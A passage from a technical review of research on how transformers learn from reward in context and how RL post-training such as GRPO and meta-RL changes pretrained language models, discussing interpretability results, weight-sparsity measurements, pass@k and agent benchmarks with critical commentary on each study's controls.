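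Byrnes made the same objection to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which replaces the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent architecture that handles long histories with less computation. He said that none of the learning curves in its first figure show the student doing better than the teacher had done within the student's context. That is a fair reason to doubt that the student has learned to discover new strategies, but it isn't evidence that no student could, because a student can't outperform a teacher that reaches the optimum.

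The choice of task also matters for the test, because in Dark Room a student might overtake an unfinished teacher just by returning to the goal more reliably. A more informative task would require several discoveries that build on each other, with the data ending before the later ones. If the student made those later discoveries, remembering an earlier success would not explain them.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a related difficulty in transformers trained to imitate three algorithms: UCB, an exact Bayesian method for choosing what to observe, and Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the future reward of each action. All three imitations did much better than untrained transformers, though that is a weak baseline. As the runs got longer, the imitation of Q-learning deteriorated most. The paper relates this to how the algorithms store information. UCB needs only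 running totals, which a network can compute by adding up the context in any order, whereas each Q-learning update depends on the estimates left by the previous ones. If this is the cause, the students Byrnes's test concerns should have the most trouble when learning takes many steps that depend on earlier ones.

### How a small transformer finds hidden rewards

Fang and Rajan analyzed the internals of a decision-pretrained transformer to find the method it uses. Their model has three layers and reads one transition per token, with the query state last. The transitions come from a random walk adjusted to resemble how animals explore, so the model never explores for itself.

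They used two kinds of environment, a 5×5 grid with a hidden reward and a maze that branches in two at each junction, with a reward at the end of one branch. The model receives each state as a vector of ten random numbers, and every test environment uses new vectors, so the model can't recognise places from training. For the maze test, they used a full seven-level tree with 127 states, which they had left out of the training data.

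In the grid, the model earned close to the maximum return once its context contained a single reward. Two Q-learning agents trained to convergence on the same transitions did worse. Fang and Rajan expected this because the transformer had already learned what such environments are like. When the context showed only a roundabout path to the reward, the model still took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance, and often crossed squares it had never seen. It was therefore doing more than retracing a successful episode. However, every task used the same grid, so the model could learn the general layout in training and only had to work out which vector belonged to which square.

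Fang and Rajan first tested whether the model works like a model-free RL algorithm, which would store a value for each state and move towards higher values. They trained linear probes to read these values from the query token. This worked in the grid, but the probes were more accurate when value was defined by straight-line distance to the reward than by the number of moves. The model therefore seems to represent geometry, from which a probe can calculate a value. In the tree mazes, the probes could read values only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the model through the maze.

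Fang and Rajan then tested for model-based planning, in which the model would trace a route from the current state to the reward, looking up the transitions in between when choosing a move. They estimated how much each stored transition contributed to the choice, and found that those near the current state and near the reward mattered, while those in between hardly did. The model could also still choose correctly when they blocked the query token's attention to the intermediate states.

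Their account of the grid has three steps:

1. Attention combines neighbouring transitions until each token carries its approximate position in the grid.
2. In the second layer, the model compares the query's position with the reward's position and computes the direction from one to the other.
3. The model picks the move closest to that direction.

Probes could decode the position and the direction by the second layer. Blocking attention to the transitions near the query or the reward hurt performance when done in the second layer, but not in the first or third. The shortcuts also fit this account. A stronger test would overwrite the direction and check whether the agent turns.

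In the tree maze, the best move is almost always back towards the root. Only six of the 127 states, on the path from the root to the reward, require a choice between left and right. The model appears to tag the stored transitions that lie on this path. At decision time, it looks for a tagged transition that involves the current state, and if it finds none, it moves towards the root. When Fang and Rajan let the final layer attend only to tagged transitions at the current state, the model's output didn't change. The output got worse when the layer could attend only to untagged ones.

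The model therefore does part of the computation while it reads, before the query gives the state it must act from. It stores the results in the KV cache, which can hold conclusions as well as a record of what happened. A stored token can't change when new information arrives, so a transition recorded before the first reward can't contain the direction to that reward. The model nevertheless did equally well in the grid from states that it had seen only before any reward, so it must also compute part of the answer when the query arrives.

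Fang and Rajan conclude that the method is neither model-free nor model-based, though that depends partly on definitions. Probes could read the path tags in earlier layers near the reward and the root, but only in later layers at the middle of the path, which suggests that the model joins up the path one piece at a time. This looks a lot like planning done in advance, whereas their experiments rule out planning at the moment of choice. They note that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had inferred model-based planning from the behaviour of their RL-trained agents, and accept that such planning may emerge in other settings.

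The researchers analysed only the best model they trained for each environment, so the others might work differently. In the tree mazes, a six-layer version had a similar internal map and a similar focus on the start and the goal. During training, each model received the correct move for every query and did not have to earn rewards. An agent trained on reward could learn the same method, but it might instead learn a cruder rule that works often enough to earn reward.

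### Temporal-difference signals in a language model

A language model can also improve from reward in its context without special training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3 70B a text game with two choices per episode. The first choice leads to an apple or an orange and never earns points, while the second earns points that depend on both choices. To do well, the model has to credit the first choice for a reward that arrives later.

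The researchers chose randomly for the first seven of 30 episodes, and the model chose after that. It did much better than chance and often found the best pair of choices, whereas the 8-billion-parameter version performed at roughly chance. A Q-learning model predicted its choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards, with total negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864 (lower is better). A model that simply repeated frequent past choices scored 5,745, worse than chance.

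To look for the computation behind this, Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few features, in the hope that each feature represents something recognisable. The researchers compared these features with the TD error of their Q-learning model. One feature, in layer 34 of the model's 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with this error and rose sharply when rewards or transitions changed unexpectedly.

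Setting this feature to zero made the model play significantly worse and made its choices less like Q-learning. Removing the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make its choices less like Q-learning. This is causal evidence that something in the TD feature affects how the model plays. But the control is weak, because a feature with almost no correlation may also be rarely active, and removing it would then do little regardless of what the TD feature represents. A better control would be an equally active feature that tracks something else.

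A second experiment tested whether the model uses reward or only continues a pattern of actions. Llama had to predict the moves of a Q-learning agent in a 5×5 grid. It predicted the same moves less accurately when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones. In this task, they also removed four features from four layers. Each feature had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Removing them made the predictions significantly worse, while removing control features from the same layers had very little effect.

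The third experiment had no rewards at all. The model read a random walk through 15 words, arranged in three closely connected groups. Demircan and colleagues compared its features with the successor representation, which lists how often each state is likely to come up in the future and which an agent can learn from TD errors. If $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities, it is

$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$$

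where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The best feature had a correlation of 0.62 with $M$, compared with 0.49 for $P$ alone. Removing the feature that best matched the TD error reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 24.3% to 18.9%. Each word has at least four possible successors, so the original figure was near the maximum, and the reduced one was still well above the 7% that random guessing would give.

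The match with $M$ may have a simpler explanation. The mixing of neighbouring words that Arditi attributed to previous-token heads corresponds to $I + P$, the first two terms of $M$ when $\gamma$ is 1. A model could therefore match the successor representation better than the transition matrix without doing any TD learning. This makes the map itself weak evidence of TD learning, but the mixing doesn't explain the correlation with TD errors, which was 0.60 at its highest, or the effect of removing the feature.

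Demircan and colleagues didn't identify the circuit that computes these signals, and they leave open whether induction heads contribute to it. Their autoencoders are also specific to each task, so the experiments don't show that one general TD mechanism operates in all three tasks.

They attribute the features to next-token prediction alone. Whether that is right depends on which version of Llama 3 70B they used, which they don't specify in the main text. Meta released both a base model and an instruction-tuned version with further training on demonstrations and human preferences. If they used the base model, prediction on text is enough to produce TD-like features. If they used the instruction-tuned version, the later training might have contributed, and repeating the experiments on the base model would show how much.

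## What reinforcement learning changes inside a pretrained language model

Developers usually apply RL to a language model that has already learned a lot from text. To see what RL adds, researchers compare the model's attention heads, weights, activations or the range of problems it can solve before and after RL. Most comparisons suggest that RL relies heavily on abilities the model already had. But in a controlled experiment from July 2026, RL also built procedures that the starting model almost never produced.

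### One GRPO step

Most of these comparisons use GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against the others to the same prompt, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when right answers are rare. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one answer out of five is right, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.45. The right answer then gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.2)/0.45$, or about +1.79, and each wrong answer gets −0.45. If four out of five had been right, each right answer would get only +0.45, and the wrong one −1.79.

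Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage $A_i$. For token $t$ of answer $i$, the algorithm computes the credit

$$c_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\, A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}\, A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to stay between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The algorithm averages the credit over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. With $\langle c \rangle$ for this average, it changes the weights to increase

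$$\langle c \rangle - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.60 doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term, which some versions leave out, penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one from before RL.

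Right after sampling, every $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1. Apart from the penalty, the gradient then has the same form as in the simplest RL algorithm, with advantages in place of rewards. The calculation doesn't identify which step made an answer right. If a right answer contains a pointless detour, GRPO makes the detour more likely too, unless it is just as common in the wrong answers.

### Comparing attention heads

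In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that become important during training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small maths model, with GRPO and another with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on worked solutions. They mapped a circuit every 100 steps. They also studied distilled models, trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

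Testing every connection in a model by patching would take too long, so they used a method that estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. The score for a connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$ is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, (\text{input of } v)}\bigg|_{k}$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the change in the model's predictions. The gradient is averaged over $m$ points between the two prompts. A connection scores highly if $u$ responds differently to the two prompts and the predictions are sensitive to that difference at $v$. Park, Jeong and Kang kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, then dropped those below a cutoff. They call a head "emergent" if it is in the trained model's circuit but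 not in the original model's. The original model's circuit had 56 heads.

| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on OpenR1-Math | 34 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K (school word problems) | 20 |

The two kinds of training differed more in how long new heads stayed in the circuit. Under supervised fine-tuning, about half of the new heads appeared in the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. By step 2,500 of the OpenR1-Math run, only one new head was in the circuit. Park, Jeong and Kang interpret this as a search that adds heads and drops those that don't help. They conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways.

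The fixed cutoff could produce some of this pattern, because a head whose score stays near the cutoff will seem to come and go even if it hardly changes. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for the main GRPO run. That may explain some, but probably not all, of the difference in lasting heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO used an even lower learning rate and still brought in many new heads after step 500.

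A bigger problem is that some of the heads identified may track the style of an answer and play no part in solving the task. The method finds heads that respond to the difference between a clean prompt and a corrupted one, and these prompts differed in how the answer began. For the trained model, the clean prompt was a problem followed by the start of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt had the start of the original model's answer instead, such as "To determine the molecular". For the original model, the two prompts switched roles. Mapping the original model's circuit again with the trained model's clean and corrupted prompts would show how many heads "emerge" without any training.

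### Turning the heads up and down

To test what the heads do, Park, Jeong and Kang changed the strength of their outputs. They took the emergent heads from step 100 of the GSM8K run and scaled them in the *original* model. The scores are percentages of problems solved on three maths benchmarks:

| Change to the heads | AIME'24 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| Output halved | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |
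| Output raised by 30% | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |

They suggest that these heads support the kind of reasoning that AIME problems require but somewhat reduce performance on the other benchmarks. But raising the heads' output lowered the AIME score exactly as much as halving it did, and both changes improved the MATH score. This looks more like the result of disturbing a tuned system than of removing an ability. The experiment had no control that scaled random heads by the same amounts, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

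The fall on AIME'24 from 13.3 to 3.3 is also small in absolute terms, equivalent to three of the test's 30 problems. If a model had a 13% chance of solving each problem and answered each one once, its score would have a standard deviation of about six points. Park, Jeong and Kang reduced this noise by averaging over several answers, but they give no error bars.

More importantly, the experiment doesn't test whether GRPO's gains depend on these heads, because it changed a model that hadn't been trained with GRPO. It shows at most that the heads already affected the model's answers before RL. A better test would replace the heads' outputs in the GRPO-trained model with their outputs from before GRPO, and check whether the improvement disappears.

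Park, Jeong and Kang tested the distilled models more directly by setting the outputs of five to ten heads to zero. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing emergent "reasoning heads" lowered the AIME'24 score from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing them raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3. Removing heads found only in the original model's circuit also gave 53.3, and removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions gave 50.0. Because removing any of the three groups improved the score by nearly the same amount, it is hard to argue that one of them is specifically responsible for reasoning.

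Park, Jeong and Kang treat a large performance drop in these ablations only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way, since setting outputs to zero can disrupt a model generally. In a small trial that replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros, removing either the reasoning heads or the original heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50. The original model was already instruction-tuned, so even a clean result would not have shown what RL adds to a base model.

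### How many weights change

Counting changed weights avoids the problem of choosing prompts. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that 68.5–96.0% of the weights stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The changes under RL were spread over nearly every weight matrix, so they don't identify a particular circuit. Repeating the training while updating only the previously changed weights produced a model that did at least as well as the first.

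Rounding explains much of why RL appears to leave most weights unchanged. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, which moves a weight by about that amount per step. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, which takes around 26 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of stored weights were identical from one step to the next, even though about 99% had a non-zero gradient, so rounding hid most of the updates. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes can add up.

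Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison with a test designed for this number format. RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning, so RL does change fewer weights, though the size of the difference depends on the measurement. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are in a 32-bit format.

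However, different RL runs change many of the same weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, 58% of the weights changed in either of two runs were changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. They think the structure of the pretrained weights causes this overlap by steering RL away from the directions that supervised fine-tuning tends to change most.

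*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that longer training also changes more weights. Among the models that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues examined, two long RL runs left 36–38% of the weights unchanged, while three other runs from the same starting model left 46–54% unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates have nearly full rank, so they can't be compressed into a few directions. A LessWrong post, *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, questions this result because a simple rank calculation counts tiny directions the same as large ones. Neither kind of count can show whether RL has built a new circuit, because a small change to a query matrix can make a head attend to a different token, while a larger change elsewhere may not affect behaviour.

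### Reusing a mode the model already had

The best evidence that RL can reuse existing mechanisms comes from *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), a study of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In thinking mode, these models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In non-thinking mode, the software adds an empty thinking block of four tokens to the prompt, and the model answers directly. The researchers trained three of these models with GRPO in non-thinking mode.

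RL raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems in non-thinking mode from 17% to 43%. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the number of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. Before RL, the model already scored 74% in thinking mode, so RL could have taught it to reason better or only made it use its existing thinking-mode behavior in non-thinking mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested these two explanations in three ways.

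First, they scaled up the change that RL had made to the weights. When the change was three times its actual size, 51% of responses contained the token that closes a thinking block, although the block in the prompt was already closed. The original model never wrote this token in 1,260 non-thinking responses, and the reward didn't depend on it. Accuracy peaked at 72%, just below the 74% that the original model reached in thinking mode.

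In the second test, the researchers had the original model read the same responses in both modes and found eight directions at each layer that captured much of the difference in activations. They then overwrote the RL-trained model's activations along these directions with the original model's while it generated answers. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, which removed 75% of the gain from RL. Overwriting the eight directions in which non-thinking activations vary most removed only 22% of the gain, and overwriting random directions removed none. Reversing the procedure, by copying activations from the RL-trained model into the original, transferred half of the gain.

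The third test traced the shift to particular attention heads. The researchers measured how far a model had moved towards thinking mode as

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \delta, v \rangle}{\|v\|^2}$$

where $v$ is the average difference in activations between the original model's two modes, and $\delta$ is the change to be measured. An $\alpha$ of 1 means that the change along $v$ is as large as the full difference between the modes. RL produced an $\alpha$ of 0.56 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

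About 90% of attention heads hardly attend to the empty thinking block. Blocking the 5% of heads that attend to it most from reading it raised $\alpha$ in the original model to 0.78, while blocking random heads gave 0.03. When the outputs of single heads were copied from the RL-trained model into the original, one head in layer 18 produced 44% of the shift caused by RL. That head was among the top 0.2% by attention to the empty block. The other two model sizes gave similar results.

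A few heads read the empty block and keep the model in non-thinking mode, and much of RL's effect passes through them. RL may not have changed these heads' weights, though, because a head's output can also change when its input from earlier layers changes. The single-head tests measured activations, not accuracy.

GRPO may move the model towards thinking mode because it rewards right answers, which resembled that mode slightly more than wrong answers to the same question did. A single GRPO step on such answers moved the original model towards thinking mode, and randomly reassigning the advantages within each group of answers removed the effect.

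Qwen3's developers had already trained it to reason, so this experiment shows RL reusing the results of earlier post-training. It doesn't show whether RL also reuses what a model learned from text alone. Zhu, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that it might, including Venhoff and colleagues' argument that base models already contain mechanisms that reasoning models later use. Ward and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning for reasoning can reuse a base model's representations. But a model can be fine-tuned for reasoning by imitation alone, so these findings don't isolate the effect of reward.

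### Induction heads and few-shot learning after RL

None of these experiments measured induction heads or function vector heads. No known study compares either kind of head, or few-shot ability, in a language model before and after RL, although one may exist.

The measurements wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give the base model and the RL-trained one the test with repeated random tokens, then compare the effects of ablating the highest-scoring heads. For function vectors, they could adapt a test by Yin and Steinhardt, who added a task's vector to prompts with shuffled labels and found that this restored accuracy in most of their models. Swapping vectors between the two models would show whether they represent tasks in compatible ways. Giving a third model a similar amount of extra next-token training would help separate the effect of reward from that of further training.

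Induction heads probably survive most RL runs, since each update is small and the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model limits large changes in behaviour. The effect on few-shot ability is harder to predict. A typical RL maths prompt contains a problem but no worked examples, so the reward does little to maintain the ability to learn from examples.

### What pass@k measures

Whether RL adds new abilities is partly a question of behaviour, which researchers often study with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each answer has a probability $p$ of being right, then

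$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@256 is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99%. In practice, researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ right ones, and use

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $k$ of those answers includes a right one.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large $k$, because it can make a model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%. If it solves the first on 90% of attempts after RL and never solves the second, its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

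A high pass@k doesn't always mean that a model can solve a problem by reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at $k = 1{,}024$. A model with a pass@k of zero may still be able to produce a right answer.

### The dispute over new strategies

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but doesn't expand the set of problems it can solve in many attempts. According to *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, the RL-trained models were right more often per attempt, but the base models solved a larger share of the problems at least once in about 1,000 attempts. The post calls this the most compelling evidence that RL mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

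By contrast, ProRL (2025) trained for much longer and reported that some problems became solvable that the starting model had failed on despite extensive sampling. A commenter on the LessWrong post calls this "a pretty hard counter" to the elicitation view and suggests that the conflicting studies trained too little or let the model's answers become too uniform. Another commenter expects RL to make the easiest changes first, starting by making existing methods more reliable, then using old circuits in new ways, and creating new behaviour only under strong pressure.

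Yuan and colleagues (2025) provide a third kind of evidence, from a synthetic task in which models learned through RL to combine skills they already had. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that the experiment started from a large pretrained model, whose training text might have included similar combinations. If so, RL would only have amplified them.

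The choice of model may matter too. Zhu, Liu and colleagues cite a finding that even random rewards produce most of the improvement on Qwen models, and the LessWrong post adds that this doesn't happen with other models. A gain shown only on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the content of the reward.

### A model with a known past

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by controlling everything the model saw. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. Under the rule b → fe, for example, the model could expand "b" into "fe" or contract "fe" back into "b". The training text consisted of random chains of such moves, applying one rule at a time.

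For the RL stage, the researchers repeatedly expanded a single letter into a string, and the model had to contract the string back to that letter. It earned a reward of 1 for ending on the right letter in the right format, whether or not the moves in between were legal. Its answer was limited to 256 tokens. At level 1, the model could solve problems within this limit by applying one rule at a time. Each higher level needed one more step than the last, so from level 2 on the model had to find a shortcut.

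Since the researchers knew every rule, they could classify each shortcut:

- A *macro* combines successive steps. With the rules c → ae and a → bc, the string "bae" contracts to "bc" and then to "a", so a model can go directly from "bae" to "a".
- A *parallel* move makes several independent contractions at once.
- A *spurious* move breaks the rules.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of problems at level 1, 18.75% at level 2, 6.25% at level 3, and none of the 32 problems at levels 4 and 5. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although its RL training had stopped at level 3. Zero successes in at least 32,768 attempts suggests that the pretrained model's average success rate at these levels was below about one in 10,000, so the improvement after GRPO is far more than a modest increase in reliability.

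GRPO first made the model better at single steps, and shortcuts appeared much later. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and became more common than single steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel moves grew later still. The model reused the macros it had found, so it didn't have to find a new shortcut by luck for each problem.

### Why failures help

The experiment also compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers in the same way, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest by next-token prediction. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It found some valid macros, but many more of its shortcuts were spurious.

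Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference through the advantages. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group succeed, and a particular move appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Ignoring clipping and the penalty term, GRPO makes the move more likely if

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Imagine that two of four answers succeed, and an illegal move appears in one success and both failures. The result is $1/2 - 2/2 = -1/2$, so GRPO discourages the move. Rejection fine-tuning never sees the failures and copies the illegal move along with the rest of the successful answer. Both methods get the same information about which answers are right, but only GRPO learns from what the wrong ones contain.

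Pretraining also determined which shortcuts models could learn through RL. The researchers varied how often one contraction followed another in the pretraining text. Models trained on text where such runs were rare never reliably developed macros or parallel moves, even when the text contained as many contractions overall as that of a more successful model. To learn these shortcuts through RL, models therefore needed some pretraining on rules applied in sequence as well as knowledge of the individual rules.

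### The same test on a language model

To check whether this happens in a pretrained language model, Abdulsalam and colleagues had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens so that the model couldn't easily rely on its earlier training, and then taught it to simplify one operation at a time. Next, they trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer and setting a limit of 128 tokens.

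Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fit within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and none contained an illegal step.

The model had learned general operations, since its macros worked with variable names it hadn't seen in training. It also correctly used one macro that RL had never required, on 7 of the 9 circuits where it applied. That macro was closely related to two that RL had required. The model never used a macro with a different structure, although one would have applied to 11 circuits.

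These results are good evidence that RL can create strategies the starting model practically never used. But the strategies are shorter routes to answers the model could in principle have reached one step at a time, and the token limit made them necessary. The researchers checked the model's written steps, not its activations, so they don't know whether a macro corresponds to a new attention circuit.

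The contrast with the Qwen3 thinking experiment makes sense because GRPO reinforces whatever successful answers the model samples. A model whose thinking mode already solves many of the problems can easily earn reward with answers resembling that mode. The rewriting model had no such mode, and its token limit ruled out the slow method on harder problems, so the rewards there went to answers with shortcuts.

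## Training language agents to improve across attempts

GRPO samples several answers to the same problem, but the model writes each one without seeing the others. A failed attempt that reveals something useful therefore gets no more reward than one that reveals nothing. Meta-RL, which LaMer and MAGE apply to language models, instead keeps earlier attempts in the model's context and rewards them for later successes. A simpler method shows a model its past answers and their scores, without the extra training. Results improve over repeated attempts with all of these methods, but a model that keeps guessing also succeeds more often when it gets more tries.

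### Crediting a failed attempt

Suppose an agent playing Minesweeper opens a cell and hits a mine. In ordinary RL, that game counts as a failure, and the agent starts the next one with no record of it. If the agent could replay the same board and see its earlier moves, it would know where one of the mines is.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, built LaMer around such replays. RL² had trained recurrent networks on a similar principle, but LaMer's memory is text. Each trial works as follows:

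1. The agent attempts a task, and the trial ends if it succeeds.
2. If it fails, a prompt asks it to identify its mistakes and write a plan for the next attempt.
3. The task restarts from the same initial state, with the earlier attempt and the written reflection in the context.
4. The trial ends after three attempts at most.

In training, the return for step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

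where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts. Ordinary RL uses only the first term. The factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much later attempts count.

A success earns 10 points, and the default $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.6. If the agent succeeds only on its third attempt, that attempt gets 10, the second gets 6 and the first gets 3.6 (ignoring discounting within attempts). Succeeding immediately still earns the most, but when that is unlikely, the agent can now earn more by exploring first.

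The formula credits early attempts whether or not they helped. However, training compares eight trials of the same task, so exploration that makes later success more likely should receive more reward on average than exploration that doesn't. Training also rewards each reflection based on how well the next attempt goes.

### LaMer's results

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, Minesweeper, and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a description. Their strongest baseline was GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same situation. For each task, LaMer trained on eight trials of up to three attempts, and GiGPO on 24 separate attempts. LaMer's training took about twice as long because attempts within a trial can't run in parallel.

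Each score is the percentage of tasks that the agent solved at least once in the given number of attempts. Reflexion is a prompting method in which an untrained model reflects on its failures.

| Method | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, three attempts | 12.1 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| GiGPO, one attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| GiGPO, three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO, three attempts with memory | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
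| LaMer, one attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| LaMer, three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer leads the memoryless GiGPO agent by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on Minesweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives these gains as 11%, 14% and 19%, which swaps Minesweeper and Webshop.) LaMer's lead is 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points in a fairer comparison, against a GiGPO agent that can also see its earlier attempts. Most of LaMer's advantage therefore comes from its training, not just from seeing earlier attempts.

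LaMer does worse than GiGPO on the first attempt in Minesweeper and Webshop, as expected from an agent that starts by exploring. A higher $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of 0.9 improves its results in Minesweeper, where the agent has the most to discover.

LaMer also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, but its advantage over GiGPO in Sokoban came mostly from better first attempts, so it is weak evidence of learning between attempts. LaMer solved 17.6% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 20.3% within three attempts, compared with 5.9% and 6.3% for GiGPO.

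To test generalisation, Jiang and colleagues added boxes to Sokoban and mines to Minesweeper. Both LaMer and the agent trained with ordinary RL got worse, but LaMer stayed ahead at every level, by about 10 points on the hardest Sokoban setting and 5 on the hardest Minesweeper one. They also trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home, and tested them on two other kinds. LaMer solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved placing two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary RL. However, the new tasks were similar to those in training. For example, the agents had practised heating an object and putting it somewhere, which is a lot like doing the same with a cooled object.

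### Learning from a failure or just trying again

A better score after three attempts doesn't prove that an agent learned from the first two. If every Minesweeper board were equally hard and every attempt independent, an agent that wins 44.1% of its games would win at least once in three attempts on

$$1 - (1 - 0.441)^3 = 82.5\%$$

of boards. LaMer reached 74.4%. Real boards differ in difficulty, so independent attempts would score lower than the formula suggests, but nobody knows how much lower.

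The same formula predicts 88.9% for the memoryless GiGPO agent, but the agent reached 55.1%. It seems to repeat nearly the same moves on each attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary RL had made the agents' play much less varied, while LaMer preserved more of the original model's variety. Variety alone raises the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, so LaMer's larger gains from retrying could come partly from varied guessing.

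The direct test is to erase the LaMer agent's memory between attempts, and the paper doesn't report it. The closest experiment compares agents trained with different memories:

| Memory | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

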